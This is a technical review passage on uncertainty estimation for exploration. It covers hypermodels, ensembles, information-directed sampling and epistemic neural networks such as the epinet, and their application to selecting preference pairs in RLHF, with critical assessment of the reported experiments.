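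### Comparisons with ensembles

Dwaracherla and colleagues began with K independent actions whose mean rewards came from N(0, 2.25), with noise of variance 1. They looked for the least computation that kept average regret over 10,000 periods below 0.01√K, which is 0.1 per period for 100 actions. For large numbers of actions, the linear hypermodel needed 50 to 100 times less computation than an ensemble.

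One reason is that M models can favour at most M different actions, so an ensemble needs many members when there are many actions. Another is that the linear hypermodel gave each action its own part of the index, which built in the actions' independence and let the hypermodel represent the exact posterior. The ensemble had no such structure. The result shows that a well-matched hypermodel can need much less computation than an ensemble, but exact Thompson sampling is also easy in this problem, and the reduction may not be as large with neural networks.

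The next test used a neural network to generate the rewards. Each action was a random vector of length 1 with 20 components, and the network had two hidden layers of three units. The researchers compared ensembles of 10, 30, 100 and 300 models with a linear hypermodel with a 30-dimensional index. The two approaches had similar regret with 200 actions, but the hypermodel had clearly lower regret when there were more actions, and enlarging the ensemble did not close the gap.

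This result is stronger than a reduction in computation would be, but it is harder to explain. Having too few samples was probably not the ensembles' only fault, since 300 models did not do much better than 10. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that training a separate network for each member is unreliable and that the linear hypermodel somehow avoids the problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the hypermodel's distribution is closer to the posterior. The test was also small, with only 331 weights and biases in the trainable base network. Increasing the index dimension from 3 to 30 reduced the hypermodel's regret, but most of the reduction came from the first increases.

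### Better results without perturbation

In the neural-network test, both the ensembles and the linear hypermodel had lower regret when they trained on the observed rewards without added noise, and the published comparison uses those versions. In a follow-up with the linear hypermodel, adding no perturbation worked best when the real noise had a standard deviation of 0 or 1. When it was 2, a perturbation of 1 was better than none. The researchers suggest that stochastic gradient descent may already supply enough randomness when the real noise is small.

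These agents are hard to interpret as posterior samplers. As the worked example showed, random starting points alone leave the models too close together. To correct this, the variance of the starting points would have to be doubled after one observation and multiplied by ten after nine, so no single setting works as the data grow. The low regret in the test is evidence that varied prior networks lead to useful exploration, but it is little evidence that the models have the right spread.

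In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) proved that in linear regression, an ensemble with random priors but no perturbation generally does not match the posterior, even with infinitely many models and well-chosen settings. It can match it exactly only when the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction. Their experiments were consistent with this. On the image dataset CIFAR10, perturbing the data did not help once they had tuned the priors, but it did help when they corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes. In a small linear bandit whose noise varied between actions, ensembles with both priors and perturbation had the lowest regret, and those with neither did far worse than the rest. The 2020 test had the same noise variance for every action, which may be part of why perturbation seemed unnecessary there.

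### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014) showed in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that Thompson sampling can be very inefficient because it never takes an action that is certain not to be the best. Suppose exactly one of eight components is valuable, and an action can test one component or be spread evenly over several. Testing one component gives a reward of 1 if it is the right one, and testing four gives 1/4 if the right one is among them. Both have an expected reward of 1/8. Without noise, however, testing four always halves the possibilities and gives one bit of information, while testing one gives about 0.54 bits on average. Thompson sampling never tests four, because that action cannot be the best. It rules out one component at a time, although three tests that each halve the possibilities would find the right one.

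Information-directed sampling takes this into account. In each period, it chooses the probabilities π of taking each action so as to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{I_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the expected regret in that period and $I_t(\pi)$ is the expected information gained about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy proved that it never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

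The information gain is hard to compute, so Dwaracherla and colleagues used a version based on variance. The agent draws many indices, generates a model from each and groups the models by which action they predict is best. Let $q_j$ be the fraction of models that favour action j. Let $\bar g_k$ be the average predicted reward of action k across all the models, and $\bar g_{k \mid j}$ its average across those that favour j. The agent then minimises

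$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \pi_k r_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \pi_k v_k}, \qquad v_k = \sum_j q_j\left(\bar g_{k \mid j} - \bar g_k\right)^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the average difference between a model's highest predicted reward and its prediction for action k. If the predicted reward of action k depends heavily on which action is best, $v_k$ is large, and trying action k will help to identify the best action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the information gain is at least $2v_k$.

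These averages require many models, since a few dozen would leave most groups empty or nearly empty. A hypermodel can generate them with little computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 500 samples on a noisy problem with 200 components, similar to the example above. Information-directed sampling located the right component essentially by bisection, while Thompson sampling ruled out components one by one and had far higher regret.

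The researchers designed both the problem and the hypermodel to make this difference visible. Their introduction refers to neural network hypermodels, but this test used a formula with one parameter per component, built to produce nearly one-hot vectors. Testing a group of components also earned a reward of 1/2 if the group contained the right one, regardless of its size. At the start, testing half the list had an expected reward of 1/4, against 1/200 for a single component, so the more informative action also had the higher expected reward. The test shows that a hypermodel can make information-directed sampling practical, but not how much the method would gain with an ordinary network on a problem that wasn't designed for it.

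### What linear hypermodels can represent

A linear hypermodel gives the base network Gaussian weights, but it can still represent a posterior with two separate peaks, for example, which a hypernetwork could represent directly. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that for any distribution over bounded functions on a finite set of K actions, there is a base network and a linear hypermodel whose random predictions match the distribution as closely as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

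The proof starts from the fact that, for any distribution over K predicted rewards, some function turns a K-dimensional Gaussian vector z into a draw from that distribution. A large enough neural network can approximate this function. Because the network's input has to be the action, the proof inserts z as the biases of K hidden units. It sets their incoming weights to zero, so they pass on z unaffected by the action. Later layers compute the K rewards from z and output the one for the input action. The linear hypermodel only copies z into those biases and sets every other parameter to a constant.

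For a single action whose mean reward is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the later layers could compute a function that rises from −1 to 1 as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01 and is flat outside that range. The bias would be Gaussian, but more than 99% of the predictions would be exactly −1 or 1.

The base network performs all the nonlinear computation in this construction, so in effect it contains a hypernetwork. The theorem allows the base network to be as large as necessary and uses an index with one dimension per action. It doesn't show that a linear hypermodel can represent every distribution when the base network is chosen in advance, or that gradient descent would find the right parameters. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore leave open whether hypernetworks might be easier to train or generalise better from limited data.

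### The difficulty with large networks

The main objection to hypermodels became the difficulty of training them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, argue that a hypermodel for all the weights of a large network has too many parameters and is hard to optimise, which makes problems such as Atari games extremely difficult. In their tests, the 2020 design also struggled on small versions of DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the large reward only by moving in the right direction at every step.

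Their algorithm, HyperAgent, applies a linear hypermodel only to the last layer. The earlier layers compute the same features for every index, and the index changes only how the last layer weights them. A fixed prior network of the same form provides the initial variation. If the last layer of a million-weight network had 256 weights, an index of dimension 30 would add 7,680 trainable parameters instead of 30 million. HyperAgent used an index of dimension 4.

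It solved DeepSea grids of up to 120 × 120, and the number of episodes it needed grew roughly in proportion to the grid's side length. The other methods tested failed on large grids. On 26 Atari games it scored 1.22, on a scale where 1 is human-level, against 0.70 for a conventional deep Q-network with the same settings. Li and colleagues had first improved the conventional agent, which scored 0.13 with its original settings, so much of the total gain came from tuning rather than from the hypermodel.

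However, the remedy makes all the sampled models share the same features, so they cannot represent uncertainty about which features matter. Li and colleagues' proof covers only the case where each state has its own fixed feature, and they conjecture that uncertainty in the last layer is enough when the network learns its features.

Hypermodels for a whole network are still used when the network is small. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) applies one to a base model with two hidden layers of 50 units. The epinet, which *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compares with large ensembles, avoids the large parameter count in another way, by leaving the base network's weights alone and adding a small network that takes the index as an input.

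## From hypermodels to the epinet and uncertain reward models

A hypermodel for a large network is large because it has to produce a value for every weight. But an agent that explores by Thompson sampling uses the weights only to predict the rewards it compares. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues, including Lu and Van Roy, therefore dropped the weights from the definition and required only that a network's predictions vary with an index.

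### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a function $f_\nu(x, z)$ of an input x and an index z, together with a reference distribution $p_z$ for the index. For a given input, variation in the output across values of z represents uncertainty that more data could remove, so an output that is the same for every z means that the ENN models any remaining randomness as noise.

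Every hypermodel is an ENN, since one can generate the weights from the index and then apply the base model:

$$f_\nu(x, z) = g_{h_\nu(z)}(x).$$

An ensemble is an ENN whose index picks one of the M members, and a conventional network is an ENN that ignores its index.

Osband and colleagues also compared ENNs with Bayesian neural networks, which express uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights of a base network. They proved that an ENN can represent any Bayesian neural network by constructing what is in effect a hypermodel.

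The reverse isn't true. For example, the linear base network θᵀx predicts 0 at x = 0 whatever its weights are, but the ENN θᵀx + bz predicts bz there, which varies with the index z. No distribution over θ can reproduce that variation. This is a modest result, because a base network with an intercept could easily do so. It shows that an ENN can express uncertainty that the weights of its base network cannot, but it doesn't show that this is an advantage.

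### Joint predictions

With no distribution over weights to compare with a true posterior, Osband and colleagues judged ENNs by their joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several outcomes together. In their example, a drawing looks like both a rabbit and a duck, and a network predicts that a random person is equally likely to call it either. People may disagree about the drawing, or they may all agree and the network hasn't yet learned which label they use. Predicting two people's labels together distinguishes these cases.

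If people disagree:

| | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: rabbit** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **First person: duck** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If people agree, but the network doesn't know on what:

| | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: rabbit** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **First person: duck** | 0 | 0.5 |

The marginal prediction, for a single person, is 0.5 in both tables. But one person's label determines the other's when people agree, and doesn't help predict it when they disagree.

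An ENN makes a joint prediction for n inputs by multiplying the probabilities for each index and then averaging over indices:

$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat P(y_i \mid x_i, z)\right].$$

A conventional network has no index to average over, so it can only produce the table with 0.25 in every cell. An ENN produces the other table if it predicts "rabbit" with certainty for positive z and "duck" with certainty for negative z.

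Two theorems connect these predictions to decisions. One shows that perfect marginal predictions can lead to choices no better than random ones. Suppose an agent guesses both people's labels and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right. If the two people always agree, guessing "rabbit" for one and "duck" for the other always earns 1, while making the same guess twice always earns 0. An agent with only marginal predictions treats the labels as independent, so it calculates an expected reward of 1/2 for every pair of guesses and has no reason to choose different labels.

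The other theorem guarantees that, for rewards between 0 and 1, acting on a joint prediction reduces expected reward by at most √(2D), where D is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct joint distribution and the predicted one. If D is 0.005, the reduction is at most 0.1. However, the prediction has to cover all the outcomes that affect the reward, and there may be many.

A bandit problem in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* shows why this matters for exploration. All but one of K actions succeed half the time. The remaining action either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. Every action has a 50% chance of success on the next try, so an agent that uses only marginal predictions can't tell which one is worth testing, and its regret grows in proportion to K. The regret of exact Thompson sampling stays bounded as K grows.

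### How the epinet works

The epinet is a small network that turns a conventional network into an ENN. With $g_\theta$ as the base network and $\phi_\theta(x)$ as features taken from it, usually its last hidden layer, the combined output is

$$f(x, z) = \underbrace{g_\theta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{e_\eta\left(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\theta(x)], z\right)}_{\text{learnable part}} + \underbrace{p\left(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\theta(x)], z\right)}_{\text{prior network}}.$$

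The index z is a Gaussian vector. The fixed prior network p and the learnable part $e_\eta$ work together as the prior and trainable networks do in a hypermodel.

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient". It means that training treats the features as constants, so the epinet learns from them without changing the base network. Osband and colleagues found that this led more reliably to good performance on new data. It also suits a pretrained base network, whose weights can stay frozen.

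Neither the base output nor the features depend on z, so the base network needs to run only once for each input, and only the epinet runs again for each new index. A hypermodel of the whole network has to run a different base model for each index. In the ImageNet experiments, a thousand passes through the epinet accounted for less than half of the computation.

The epinet also needs far fewer parameters than a linear hypermodel. The ImageNet epinet had a 30-dimensional index, 50 hidden units and 1,000 output classes, so its learnable output layer had 1.5 million weights. The smallest base network used with it has about 25 million weights, so a linear hypermodel of that network with the same index would need nearly 800 million parameters.

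Osband and colleagues proved that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, a linear epinet approaches the exact posterior as the index dimension grows, if its training data are perturbed in the same way as a hypermodel's. They call this a sanity check. They left out the perturbation on ImageNet, where the same image nearly always has the same label.

### The ImageNet comparison

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was still a standard test for new network designs in 2021. Osband and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from different random starting weights and formed ensembles of up to all 100. They also trained epinets on top of frozen ResNets of four sizes.

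The epinets made much better joint predictions than the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters in total than two of the ensemble's members. But they barely changed classification accuracy or marginal predictions.

The joint test used batches of ten images, each batch made by repeating two photographs. The labels of ten unrelated photographs are almost independent, so they would hardly distinguish one method from another, whereas copies produce large differences. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct label of a photograph. For ten copies, a conventional network assigns ten correct labels a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, while an ENN that treats the copies as sharing one unknown label assigns 0.5. Osband and colleagues also cropped and flipped the copies at random to check that the epinets weren't benefiting from exact repetition, and the results were similar.

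The conventional ResNet was bound to do badly on this test, so the comparison with the ensemble is more informative. The ensemble's members, though, differed only in their random initialization and had no prior networks. On smaller synthetic problems, the epinet also compared well with ensembles that had prior networks. But the epinet's predictions got worse quickly when its prior network's output was too large.

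### Bandits and reinforcement learning

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tested whether better joint predictions lead to better decisions. The DeepMind team scored several kinds of ENN on synthetic classification problems, then used each to explore a bandit problem with 1,000 actions. Bandit performance had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 with the quality of marginal predictions. The correlations come from only six kinds of agent, each run several times, so they are weaker evidence than the number of plotted points suggests.

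The epinet had lower regret than large ensembles and used orders of magnitude less computation. But its prior network came from the same distribution as the networks that generated the rewards, an advantage it wouldn't have in real problems.

The reinforcement-learning tasks removed this advantage because researchers had designed them by hand instead of generating them from random networks. The epinet still performed about as well as large ensembles with prior networks, with far less computation. Only these two methods consistently solved the larger versions of DeepSea, the grid that the 2020 hypermodel had failed to solve. The epinet handled changes in reward scale less well than the other methods, which is consistent with its sensitivity to the size of the prior network.

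Other groups have since compared epinets with ensembles and found mixed results. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used both to make an agent cautious when it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the epinet version had normalised returns of 97, 102 and 106 with small, medium and large datasets, compared with 97, 101 and 104 for the ensemble. Returns on a pole-balancing task were also close, and the epinet needed much less computation.

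Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, tested epinets in GFlowNets, which learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. An epinet beat an ensemble of output layers on an 8 × 8 grid, but on a 16 × 16 grid with a limited budget, it did about as poorly as a method with no measure of uncertainty. A modified version, which picked one of the prior's small networks at random instead of blending them, found all four high-reward regions. Picking one network is closer to what an ensemble does.

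### Unfamiliar inputs

A model that estimates its uncertainty should be less confident about inputs unlike its training data. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the ImageNet epinets on three altered datasets without retraining them. On photographs that other researchers had selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, accuracy stayed below 10%. On artificially corrupted photographs, the epinet's error rate was about the same as the plain ResNet's.

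The dataset most relevant to epistemic uncertainty contained only objects from outside the training classes. The ResNets and the ensembles were more confident about these objects than about familiar ones. The epinet did slightly better, but it was about as confident about one group as the other. On the other two datasets, its joint predictions were far better than those of the ResNets and ensembles. The joint test cannot detect overconfidence about unknown classes, because scoring requires a correct label. Lu and colleagues concluded that epinets are "far from the complete solution" and suggested that epinets need stronger priors.

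Later work on a much simpler problem supports that suggestion. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to clusters of points separated by gaps. Both an ordinary ensemble and an ENN with the usual kind of prior network became confident in the gaps. Such a prior network is close to a straight line over the range tested, so the points on either side of a gap nearly determine its value in between. With a prior made of random cosine waves, whose typical wavelength the designer chooses, the uncertainty in the gaps remained. With the usual prior, an agent that explores where it is uncertain would overlook them.

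### Choosing which responses to compare

From 2024, the group applied these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's preferences. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Human labels are expensive, so it matters which pairs of responses the raters see.

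Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model whose weights they left unchanged. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt. The best method, double Thompson sampling, drew two members of the ensemble at random and compared the response each scored highest. It needed only about a tenth as many pairs to match the performance reached with 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. It also did much better than the best method without uncertainty estimates, so the gain didn't come only from preferring responses with high predicted rewards.

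Another method, infomax, chose the pair whose outcome the ensemble members disagreed about most. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about poor responses that the agent would never use.

These experiments trained only the reward model. For its final answer, the system picked the highest-scoring of 100 responses from the unchanged language model.

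### Training the language model as well

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model at the same time. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Their reward model starts as a copy of the same network, with the output layer replaced by a "head" that turns the final features into a reward.

The head has one network for the best estimate of the reward and an ensemble of 100 members to represent uncertainty. Each member is the sum of a fixed prior network and a trainable network, both with two hidden layers. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Only the best-estimate network can change the shared features. The ensemble members train with those features frozen, which serves the same purpose as the epinet's stop-gradient.

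For each prompt, the current language model generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Member z gives response Y the reward r(Y, z) and predicts that a rater will prefer it to Y′ with probability

$$p_z(Y \succ Y') = \frac{e^{r(Y, z)}}{e^{r(Y, z)} + e^{r(Y', z)}}.$$

The algorithm sends the rater the pair for which this probability has the highest variance across the 100 members. If every member predicts 0.5, the variance is zero, because the members agree that people would be evenly split on the pair. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer to the truth. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

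Using the variance of the probabilities rather than of the rewards also avoids counting differences in reward that don't affect the predicted choices. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that adding a constant to all of a member's rewards doesn't change the choices it predicts, so members can disagree widely about rewards and still predict the same choices. The constant cancels in the formula above.

This selection rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues call it information-directed, but unlike information-directed sampling, it has no term for regret. They don't explain the change. The reason may be that the responses now come from a language model that improves during training, so fewer candidates are too poor to be worth learning about.

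### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that a rater would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's, measured on 1,000 new prompts. But a comparison of the four methods tested shows that offline RLHF differs from the full algorithm in several ways.

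| Method | Source of the responses for labelling | Affirmative nudge | Uncertainty guides the choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | original model | no | no |
| Periodic | model retrained every 25,600 labels | no | no |
| Online | model updated every 64 labels | yes | no |
| Information-directed | model updated every 64 labels | yes | yes |

The affirmative nudge is a small positive number added to the training signal. The signal for a response is normally its predicted probability of beating the other response, minus one half, so a response predicted to lose gets a negative signal. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave lower win rates than the nudge.

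The periodic and online methods both did much better than offline RLHF, even though neither measures uncertainty. So part of the tenfold saving comes from collecting labels on the responses of an up-to-date model, and in the online case from the nudge that keeps training stable. The effect of using uncertainty is the remaining difference between the online and information-directed methods. This comparison is fairly clean. The information-directed method also had a larger network for its best estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger network didn't help the other methods.

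They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. However, the tenfold saving in labels is for the whole algorithm. They show the separate effects only as curves and don't state how many labels uncertainty-guided exploration saves by itself.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters' choices in the experiment, and no people provided labels. The simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model, so the agent couldn't simply copy it. But it generated choices with the same formula that the agent's reward model assumes, and it also determined the final win rates. The results therefore show that the algorithm learns a simulator's preferences efficiently. Real raters may be inconsistent in ways that the formula doesn't capture, and a model can learn to get high scores from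 a simulator with responses that people wouldn't like. The 2024 experiments had the same limitation, with a simulator based on Gemini Pro.

The paper's abstract also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$w(L) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where L is the number of labels and L₀ and b are constants. The curves predict that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. The offline experiments used 200,000 labels, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It also assumes that both methods would eventually approach a win rate of 100%. A small error in the fitted exponent b for offline RLHF would change the predicted gain a great deal.

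### The return to ensembles

For their 2026 algorithm, the researchers went back to an ensemble with prior networks instead of using a hypermodel or an epinet. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer had proposed this design in 2018, but the 2026 algorithm confines the ensemble to the last layers. The original objection to ensembles was the computation needed to train them. That objection is much weaker when all 100 members share a network of 9 billion parameters and each adds only a small head.

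The members also train on the same labels with no artificial noise added, so they probably agree more than posterior samples would, for the reason shown in the worked example for ensemble sampling. This may matter less here than in Thompson sampling, because the algorithm only ranks pairs by their variance. If every variance were too small by the same factor, the algorithm would still choose the same pairs.

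As with HyperAgent, the ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about which features matter because its members share the same features. Asghari and colleagues' suggestions for future work include representing uncertainty deeper in the reward model and in the language model itself.
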